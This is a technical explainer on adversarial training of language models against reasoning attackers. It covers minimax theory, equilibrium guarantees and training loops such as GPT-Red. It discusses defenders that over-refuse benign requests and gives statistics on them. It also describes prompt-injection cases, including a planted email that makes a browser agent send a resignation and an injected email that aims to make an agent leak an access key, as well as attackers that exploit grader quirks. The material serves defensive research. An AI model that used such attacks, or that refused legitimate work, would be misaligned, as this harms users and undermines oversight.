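# Adversarial training against attackers that learn and reason: game structure, convergence, attack budgets and gradient masking

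## What is adversarial training, and what changes when the attacker is a model that reasons?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model to respond correctly to them, and repeat the search on the updated model. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after noticing that a change too slight for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Developers now also use it to help language models resist text written to make them break their rules.

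In adversarial training, the attacker is the model or procedure that produces harmful inputs, and the defender is the model that has to withstand them. For most of the method's history, the attacker was a short numerical routine. Since about 2025, developers have increasingly replaced it with a second language model that plans in text, tries its attacks on the defender and revises them. The older theory still applies to such an attacker, but only under conditions that are rarely met in practice.

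### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of the training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the defender's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L$ grows as the defender's answer gets worse, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. For each input, the inner maximisation looks for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that harms the current defender most. The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the data. If even the worst change causes almost no loss, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools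 the defender, however the attacker searches for one. The formula does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

In the image experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ was a small box around each picture, within which every pixel could change by at most $\varepsilon$. The researchers searched the box using projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. PGD starts from a random point in the box and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. It moves every pixel a fixed distance in that direction, returns any pixel that has left the box to the edge (the projection), and repeats. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ were enough, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The defender then takes an ordinary training step on the altered pictures.

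It isn't obvious that this last step lowers the worst-case loss, because changing $\theta$ also changes the worst case. Danskin's theorem justifies the step when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neural networks of this kind aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

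Adversarial training produced real but partial robustness. A network that reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures after ordinary training reached 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% when the same attack ran for twenty steps.

### Why text is harder to search

The attacks that matter for language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get content the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for instance to extract private data or delete files. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the second term slightly differently. It also counts a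 user's attempt to override the system developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, and reserves "indirect" for attacks placed in third-party material, such as a web page, a document or tool output.

Indirect prompt injection goes back to Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, attributes it to the design of applications that blur the line between data and instructions by feeding retrieved text to a language model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from tests of the company's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

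A threat model states what an attacker may change, see and query, and what counts as success. For images, the set $\mathcal{S}$ specified most of this. Text has no obvious counterpart to $\varepsilon$. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check a language model's inputs by eye, so there is little value in making an attack invisible. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in evaluations of the model. The threat model must also specify what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which the attacker sees everything inside the defender, including gradients, only the scores it assigns to possible outputs, or only the finished text.

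Researchers use "attack success rate" for two different quantities. Jain and colleagues mean the fraction of attacks that work, while Wallace and colleagues mean the percentage of test scenarios in which at least one attack works. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts per scenario has a success rate of 1% by the first definition and 63% by the second.

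PGD depends on small changes to pixels. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change one by a small step along the gradient. The gradient gives only a linear estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another, and that estimate may be poor. The best-known way around this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps in a string attached to a request, then runs the model on a large batch of candidates to find out which one actually helps.

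The trial runs take a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for GCG to produce a 20-token suffix, whereas the CIFAR10 defender was trained against an attack that took seven gradient steps. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. That may be tolerable for someone who wants to break one model once, but adversarial training has to repeat the search for each example and again as the defender changes. Fresh attacks on 1,000 examples would take 256 million queries. Optimising a single suffix for many requests, as Zou and colleagues also did, reduces the computation per request, but then the defender has only one string to learn to ignore.

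Another drawback is that the strings are mostly gibberish. Jain and colleagues found that a simple filter for improbable text caught nearly all of them. A defender trained only on such strings gets little exposure to the fluent, plausible attacks that people write.

### From perturbations to policies

The alternative is to stop solving a new search problem for every input and to train something that produces attacks. Call $A(x)$ the set of attacks that the threat model allows in situation $x$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the attacks in $A(x)$; a language model that reads a description of the situation and writes an attack is one example. If $\Pi$ is the class of policies available and $L(\theta,x,a)$ the defender's loss under attack $a$, the objective becomes:

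$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(\theta,x,a)\big]$$

Whether this is still the old problem depends on $\Pi$. Hold the defender fixed. On any given $x$, the average loss under a policy can't exceed the loss under the worst attack on that $x$, since an average never exceeds the maximum. The policy version is therefore never larger than the original. If $\Pi$ contains a policy that puts all its probability on a worst attack for every $x$, the two are equal:

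$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(\theta,x,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)}L(\theta,x,a)\Big]$$

A worst attack exists when texts have a maximum length, because there are only finitely many of them. A language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability, so it could at best come arbitrarily close to equality, but that hardly matters here. If the equality holds for every $\theta$, it also holds after the outer minimisation, and the guarantee that came with Mądry's formula applies unchanged.

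In practice, there are three gaps between the two sides. One arises when the attacker's policy class is too restricted to express the worst attack. A model that only writes single messages can't represent an attack that needs a conversation. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD, is an example from image work. Mądry and colleagues found that at large $\varepsilon$, networks trained against it overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD.

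Optimisation is also imperfect, so the class may contain a far better attacker than the one training finds. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write questions that draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In their most successful setting, 78% of the questions contained the same word. The attacker had converged on one thing that worked, and its reward did not encourage it to look for others.

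Limited sampling is another problem, because even with a good policy, the defender sees only the attacks drawn from it. An attack that the policy writes once in 10,000 draws has about a 90% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. Perez and colleagues note that a run of test cases with no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution tested, which is much weaker than evidence about the worst case.

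All three tend to make the defender look better than it is, and we can't tell by how much from the training loss. A low loss can mean that the weaknesses are gone or that the attacker can't find them. The classic example of the second is gradient masking, where misleading gradients hide attacks that still work. For images, the clustering of PGD's restarts gave some reason to think the search was finding attacks close to the strongest possible. There is less reason to think so for text, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour by large and unpredictable amounts, as Nasr and colleagues note.

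The advantage of a trained policy is that it keeps what it learned from earlier attacks in its weights and can write a new attack in one pass, whereas PGD and GCG in their basic forms start each search from scratch. But the policy learned this against a particular defender. Once the outer step changes $\theta$, the old worst attack may be harmless, and the policy needs either more training or a way to find out how the new defender behaves, such as querying it before committing to an attack.

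### How an attacker learns from reward

Training a policy doesn't require gradients from the defender. Reinforcement learning, in its policy-gradient form, needs only a score. The attacker, with parameters $\phi$, writes an attack $a$; the defender responds; a judge, which may be a program or another model, returns a reward $r$. The update then follows an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_{\phi}\log \pi_{\phi}(a\mid x)\big]$$

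which raises the probability of attacks that scored above a baseline $b$ and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Discrete text is no obstacle, because the only gradient here belongs to the attacker's own probabilities.

The difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains an extra model to predict the expected reward, typically one about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper substitute called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of output $i$, the number that takes the place of $r-b$, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

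$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks on one scenario, and one earns a reward of 1 for succeeding while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attack gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update strongly reinforces the successful attack. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.) The attacker then learns nothing from that scenario about how to succeed, even if a working attack exists. Unlike a mathematics problem,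 a defender in training keeps getting harder to beat, so the attacker can find more and more often that all its attacks on a scenario fail.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a larger advantage. One success in a group of 64 gets about +7.9, whereas each success in a group where half the attacks succeed gets +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats favouring low-variation groups in this way as a bias and mentions a proposal to drop the division, but adds that this would give less weight to prompts with only a few correct answers, which may carry a valuable signal. That seems a reason to keep the division when training an attacker to find rare failures.

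### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what guides the next attempt and in what they keep from the last one.

| Kind | What guides the next attempt | What carries over to a new input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gradient | The defender's gradients | Nothing, in the basic form | PGD in Mądry and colleagues; GCG in Zou and colleagues |
| Search | Scores of earlier candidates | Nothing, unless someone saves the successes | A genetic algorithm with a language model proposing the changes, in Nasr and colleagues |
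| Reinforcement-learned | Habits that reward built up in training | The attacker's weights | The question-writer of Perez and colleagues |
| Reasoning agent with query access | The defender's responses, which the attacker reads and reasons about before it submits | The weights, where developers have trained them | The browser-agent attacker of OpenAI |

The categories in the table overlap. GCG chooses among its candidates by trying them, much as a search method does, and developers usually train their best reasoning agents by reinforcement learning. The table leaves out human attackers, though Nasr and colleagues report that experts still routinely outperform automated methods.

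Today's trained attackers descend fairly directly from the 2022 experiment, in which Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answer them, and a classifier judge whether the answers were offensive. Before the attacker was trained, 3.7% of its half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the share above 40%, but the attacker came to rely on one word. Much of the later work on red teaming, a term borrowed from the military for attacking one's own system to find its faults, tried to make the attacks more varied. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used exploration strategies from reinforcement learning, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined automatically generated rewards with multi-step training.

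The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 drafts a prompt injection while reasoning and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the whole process. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks had produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted action. The company's post supports the claim with one demonstration and gives no success rates. The attacker could also see the agent's reasoning, an advantage outsiders lack because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to users.

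Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence that the querying itself helps. They had a language model with no special training as an attacker query a defender, either in independent attempts or sequentially, seeing each response before trying again. More queries raised the success rate in both cases, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. Their system, GPT-Red, also trains the attacker at large scale, against defenders that learn at the same time.

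## What game do attacker and defender play, and what would an equilibrium guarantee?

A game is defined by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. Mądry's minimax formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In a general-sum game, the players have separate objectives, and an outcome can be bad for both. The rules must also specify whether the players choose simultaneously or in turn, and whether each has to pick one strategy (a pure strategy) or may draw one at random with chosen probabilities (a mixed strategy).

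Several groups that train attackers and defenders together argue that a defender would be safe at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The strength of that guarantee depends on the rules of the game.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops only one attack. The defender loses 1 if an attack gets through and 0 otherwise.

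| Defender's loss | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0 | 1 |
| Defence B | 1 | 0 |

If the defender commits first and the attacker knows the choice, the attacker uses the attack that the defence doesn't match, and the defender loses 1. If the attacker commits first and the defender knows the choice, the defender picks the matching defence and loses nothing. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one side can always do better by switching.

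Now suppose the defender chooses in secret, picking defence A with probability $p$. Attack A then gets through with probability $1-p$ and attack B with probability $p$. The attacker will use whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best at $p=1/2$ and loses 1/2 on average. An attacker that picks each attack with equal probability guarantees the same average loss, whatever the defender does. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem generalises this result to all finite zero-sum games with mixed strategies, where the value is the same whichever side commits to its strategy first.

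A developer who releases a model commits first. The model's weights stay fixed while attackers try one thing after another, so they can find out which defence they face. Choosing a defence at random helps only while the choice stays secret. If the developer chooses once, before release, one probe reveals the choice and the loss goes back to 1. If the system chooses again for every request, each attempt succeeds half the time, and an attacker who needs one success in ten attempts gets it 99.9% of the time.

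The table leaves out an advantage the defender has because a language model reads the prompt before it responds. The developer commits to a policy for responding to every possible prompt, but within the conversation the defender moves second. A policy that recognised both attacks and applied the right defence to each would lose nothing. Much of what follows depends on whether such a policy exists.

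### The safety theorem of Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) motivates the system with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The defender tries to raise the average score $V$ and the attacker tries to lower it. According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends.

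The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender $\pi_D^*$ gives an unsafe response to some prompt $y_0$. An attacker that always sent $y_0$ would push the average score down to −1. Since the equilibrium attacker $\pi_A^*$ can't gain by switching, it must already be holding the defender to −1. But then the defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so it would gain by changing alone and the pair was not an equilibrium after all. In symbols, the assumption would require

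$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;V(y_0,\pi_D^*)=-1\;<\;0\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_{\text{refuse}})\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*),$$

which is impossible.

The argument doesn't depend on anything special about refusal. We can put any other available defender $\pi$ in the refuser's place, and the same steps show that the equilibrium defender scores at least as well on its worst prompt as $\pi$ does on its own worst prompt:

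$$\min_{y}\, r(y,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\,\min_{y}\, r(y,\pi)$$

An equilibrium guarantees only the best worst-case score that the available defenders allow. The safety theorem follows because one of these defenders, the refuser, never scores below zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs an attacker that can switch to $y_0$. If the attacker can't write the harmful prompt, it can't exploit the defender's mistake, which can then survive at equilibrium. In practice, Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites a given request and sends a single message. Training rewards it for keeping the request's intent and penalizes it for drifting from the original model's way of writing. Liu and colleagues accept that, with such constraints, the guarantee covers only attackers that satisfy them.

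The theorem leaves an important gap for attacks spread over a conversation. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies "mosaic" attacks, which split a harmful objective into requests that are each innocuous. If the judge scores each exchange separately, every exchange can score 0 or more, consistent with the theorem, while the conversation as a whole gives the attacker what it wanted.

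A safe response must also exist for every prompt. For a chatbot, refusal is a plausible candidate. La Malfa and colleagues explicitly assume that a conversation in which the defender refuses at every turn never counts as a failure, and they call this refusal safety. The assumption doesn't cover a defender that answers four requests and refuses the fifth, because the attacker already has the four answers.

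"Safe" here means that the reward model classifies the response as safe. If it misclassifies a harmful response as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for finding that response and the defender gets none for avoiding it, so it can persist at equilibrium. An evaluation that uses the same model would miss it too. This is a concern for another co-training system, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses Qwen3Guard both to reward the players and, by default, to judge the results. The paper separately compares Qwen3Guard's verdicts with those of GPT-4o.

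Finally, the players have to be at an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't promise that training will reach one. A weaker guarantee holds near an equilibrium. If neither side could improve its average score by more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the same proof shows that the defender's average score on every prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$. When safe responses score 0, no prompt draws an unsafe response more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the time. Keeping that fraction to one in a thousand requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.0005. But $\varepsilon$ has to account for the best attacker the rules allow, and training only tests the defender against the attacker it happened to produce.

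Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100% during training, and they take this as a sign that training approached the safe region. But one of their defenders, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, still responded harmfully to about 32% of the jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, down from 86% before training. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would not give those harmful responses unless the prompts fall outside the attacker's permitted range or the judge is wrong about them.

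### What MAGIC's sequential version adds

Wen and colleagues remark in a footnote that Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees safety "only in expectation". The proof covers every prompt, so the expectation that matters is over the defender's own random choices. Language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. In that case the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, and a helpful answer worth +1 can offset a harmful one worth −1.

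A small example shows that this can happen at equilibrium. Suppose there are two prompts. On prompt 1, the defender scores 0 for refusing and −1 for anything else. On prompt 2, it scores +1 for a helpful answer and −1 for a harmful one. The defender refuses prompt 1 and gives each answer to prompt 2 half the time. The attacker always sends prompt 1. Either prompt would give the attacker an average of 0, so it has no reason to switch. The defender can't gain by improving its behaviour on prompt 2, because the attacker never sends it. So this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer prompt 2 harmfully half the time.

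MAGIC rules this out by treating the game as sequential and using a stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender must give the best available response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would not send, and the attacker must play its best strategy against that defender. In the example, the defender would have to give the helpful answer to prompt 2 every time. Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0, then every response the equilibrium defender gives with nonzero probability also scores at least 0.

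In effect, the theorem shows that a defender that responds optimally to every prompt also responds safely to every prompt. This is because a best response puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the highest score can't be lower than the fallback's. The argument doesn't depend on the attacker or require the game to be zero-sum, so it still applies to MAGIC, whose attacker gets an extra reward for keeping to the required format.

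This guarantee is stronger than Self-RedTeam's, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the defender responds optimally to every prompt. Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by updating one player while the other stays fixed. The defender therefore trains on the prompts that the current attacker writes. Prompts that this attacker hardly ever writes contribute almost nothing to the defender's reward, and those are the prompts where subgame perfection requires more than a Nash equilibrium does. The defender may generalise to them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

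### AdvGame's case against a zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum formulation. Their system, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues think this would make the attacker's task too easy, and that training would end up far from the equilibrium, with a defender that isn't robust.

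Their solution is to reward the attacker for making the defender comply when the original request is harmful and deflect when it is benign. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Another check rejects attacks that change the meaning of the original request.

It isn't clear that the gibberish argument applies to Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum system that Paulus and colleagues have in mind. Its classifiers label each response as harmful or not and as a refusal or not. Gibberish would presumably count as neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender would get the maximum reward for giving it in response to a benign request. The danger is the opposite one, that the defender isn't penalized for poor answers. Liu and colleagues did find that quality fell. After self-play, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval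 2, an instruction-following benchmark, dropped from 33% to 21%. Mixing in ordinary supervised training on good answers raised it to 35%.

Separate objectives also change what an equilibrium can guarantee. Self-RedTeam's proof relied on the attacker gaining from any prompt that hurts the defender. In AdvGame, a prompt that elicits gibberish hurts the defender but may not benefit the attacker. Any guarantee therefore has to come from the defender responding well to each prompt, as in MAGIC, while the attacker's objective determines which prompts the defender trains on.

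Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Each player pays a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. If every probability can be adjusted independently, the best defender against a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward. The attacker's best policy has the same form, so it keeps some probability on every prompt its reference model could write. This gives the defender at least a slight incentive to respond well to each of them, and the equilibrium with the neglected prompt 2 disappears.

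Under the same formula, the probability of a harmful response never reaches zero. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful response and a safe one, and the harmful one's reward is lower by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium defender is about 22,000 times less likely to give the harmful response than the safe one. Real networks also share parameters across prompts, so developers can't adjust each probability independently.

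A subtler problem with the uniqueness argument is that it lets the defender's best response depend on whether the original request was harmful, which a deployed model isn't told. This doesn't matter if the wording of the attack shows whether the request was harmful. But when the same wording could come from either kind of request, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, so the defender's problem is no longer independent of the attacker's policy.

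### The defender that refuses everything

The always-refusing defender used in Self-RedTeam's proof also exposes a weakness in it. La Malfa and colleagues consider a game scored only on malicious conversations, where the defender gets −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Their Proposition 6.1 shows that, under refusal safety, a defender that always refuses gets 0 against every attacker. Since 0 is the highest possible payoff, refusing everything is optimal. It also forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker, because every attacker does equally badly against it. Several of the same researchers had described this degeneracy earlier in 2026, in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, and the proposition extends it to conversations.

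Training that reached this equilibrium would look completely successful if judged by attack success rate. The attacker would also stop learning, since all its attacks would earn the same reward.

The usual remedy is to penalize refusal. In the small example from the beginning, this means adding a row for refusal and a column for benign requests, with a loss of $c$ for refusing a benign request.

| Defender's loss | Attack A | Attack B | Benign request |
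|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defence B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | $c$ |

Without the last column, the defender can't do better than to refuse everything. If that column is included and the attacker may also send benign requests in the hope of a refusal, the defender does best to use each defence with probability $c/(1+2c)$ and refuse the rest of the time. It then refuses a third of the time if $c=1$, and five times in six if $c=0.1$. Rewarding benign tasks therefore makes refusal less attractive, but a defender that can't tell the requests apart will still refuse some of them. Refusal would have no advantage if the defender could tell them apart, because it would then have zeros in every column.

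Self-RedTeam's attacker does play this way. Besides disguising harmful requests, it rewrites benign ones to look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses them. The defender earns $+h$ for a harmless response and $-h$ for a harmful one. It also earns $+f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and $-f$ for the reverse. MAGIC uses the same scheme, with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), another co-training paper, reports equal weights for safety and helpfulness, with benign tasks making up half of each defender batch.

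The theorem depends on the weights $h$ and $f$. Under Self-RedTeam's scheme, refusing a benign request scores $h-f$, while giving a harmful answer to one scores $f-h$. The sign of the score separates safe responses from unsafe ones only if $h > f$. In that case, a defender that always refuses still scores above zero on every prompt, and the safety proof holds.

Guaranteeing usefulness needs a further assumption, that some available defender answers every benign request safely and refuses every harmful one. Such a defender scores $h+f$, the maximum, on every prompt. By the inequality derived from the proof, an equilibrium defender must then also score the maximum on every prompt, so every equilibrium is both safe and useful.

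Liu and colleagues do not address this point. In an appendix, they change the game to forbid defenders from refusing benign requests and state that the theorem then applies "verbatim". But the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The proof can be repaired by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that distinguishes harmful from benign requests perfectly, but someone would have to show that such a defender exists. In training, penalties replace the constraints. Liu and colleagues rely on a standard result that large enough penalties keep the error bounded, but they don't calculate the bound for their system.

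A perfect defender may not exist in conversations. La Malfa and colleagues call a request ambiguous if answering it is useful in one conversation but gives the attacker the last piece of something harmful in another. They prove that if such a request exists, no defender that sees only the current message can rule out harm and still be of any use in the benign conversation. Such a defender can't tell the two conversations apart, so to be safe it must refuse in both. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, because the detail that distinguishes the conversations may have come earlier.

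They propose instead choosing, among defenders that never fail on malicious conversations, the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case. To do this, they introduce a "watchman", a running record that tracks whether it is still safe to answer. With an exact record, a defender can be both safe and useful, provided that benign conversations never require an answer that could complete a harmful mosaic, and that conversations with the same record can share a helpful answer. In the worst case, a record of $m$ relevant fragments needs $2^m$ states, which take only $m$ bits of memory. But the defender must also know which combinations of fragments are dangerous, and learning this from an unstructured judge can take exponentially many queries.

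Experiments show that current rewards for benign tasks don't remove the incentive to refuse. Before training, one of Liu and colleagues' Llama models answered 98% of benign prompts phrased to look harmful. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered 53%, even though the reward penalised such refusals. With private reasoning it answered 85%, and with added supervised training 94%. When La Malfa and colleagues trained a Gemma model, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak requests fell from 42% to 36%, but its refusal rate on benign requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. A lower attack success rate can therefore come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds.

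No one has proved that training with these rewards leads a neural network to a defender that is both safe and useful. The nearest result is that if an imperfect watchman misses a dangerous point in the conversation with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. A 1% miss rate therefore allows up to a 10% chance of failure over ten turns. But $\delta$ is the worst-case miss rate, and the average measured on a test set can be much lower. That average can't replace $\delta$ in the bound, because an attacker can steer the conversation towards the histories that the watchman misses.

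## How are attacker and defender trained against each other?

The equilibrium guarantees describe a pair of strategies that no training run has been shown to reach. In practice, developers have the attacker and defender play many rounds and adjust each model according to its results. The systems introduced so far do this differently, and GPT-Red comes first here because its loop is the most elaborate.

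### One iteration of GPT-Red

Each iteration starts from an ordinary task an AI agent might do for a user. Wallace and colleagues took most of these tasks from the collections they already used to train their models' general abilities, such as web research, email and coding, and turned them into attack scenarios. The training program samples one task, with its conversation and files, and picks one defender from a pool of several models.

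It then chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve. The attack usually goes in the result of a tool call, which is a request from the agent to other software, for example to run a search or open a message. Suppose the user wants a summary of the week's email. The attacker might get to edit the body of one message, with the goal of making the agent post a secret access key to an outside server. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the email. It can't edit privileged material, such as the file in which the user keeps standing instructions for the agent.

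The attacker writes a draft to a file and passes it to a tool, which puts the draft into the email and runs the defender. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models and, in some scenarios, the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. The attacker can then edit the file and try again. It also has a terminal, so it can write code that assembles attacks from parts. In one scenario, the defender was guarding a secret PIN, and the attacker learned to find it by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities.

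When the attacker stops, it submits one final version, and the program discards the earlier queries. Wallace and colleagues don't explain this choice, but it makes sense for training both sides. If only the final attack counts, a failed query doesn't reduce the attacker's reward, so the attacker can use queries to test how the defender reacts. Training the defender on those queries would fill its batches with attacks that the attacker had already abandoned. The defender also samples its responses, so an attack can succeed once by luck during the search, but it has to succeed again as the final submission to earn a reward.

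Before that happens, ordinary code and language-model judges check whether the attack is valid. It may have to stay within a length limit or match the format of a real tool response. An invalid attack earns zero, even if it would have worked. Otherwise, the attacker could learn to win in ways that aren't open to a real adversary. Someone who controls a web page can change its text, but not how the agent's search tool works. For jailbreaks, the program also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new.

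These validity checks aren't perfect. In one example, the system's instructions forbade emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Penalizing the defender for such a reply teaches it a quirk of the grader instead of anything about security. The researchers consider their checks highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples and give no error rate.

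If the attack passes, the program inserts it at the chosen place and resumes the defender from there. In the example, the agent has already decided to open the email and now reads the altered version. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted the attack and completed the user's task. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but writes a useless summary, both have failed, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

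### A worked attacker update

MAGIC and AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, both use GRPO for this last step. Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks on one scenario, and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\operatorname{mean}=\tfrac{2}{8}=0.25,\qquad \operatorname{std}=\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433,$$

and the advantages are

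$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx +1.73,\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58.$$

The update makes every token of the two successful attacks more likely and every token of the six failures less likely. It treats the sentence that fooled the defender the same as the padding around it. AdvGRPO takes two gradient steps on each batch and limits the change by ignoring a token once its probability has risen by 20% in a successful attack or fallen by 20% in a failed one.

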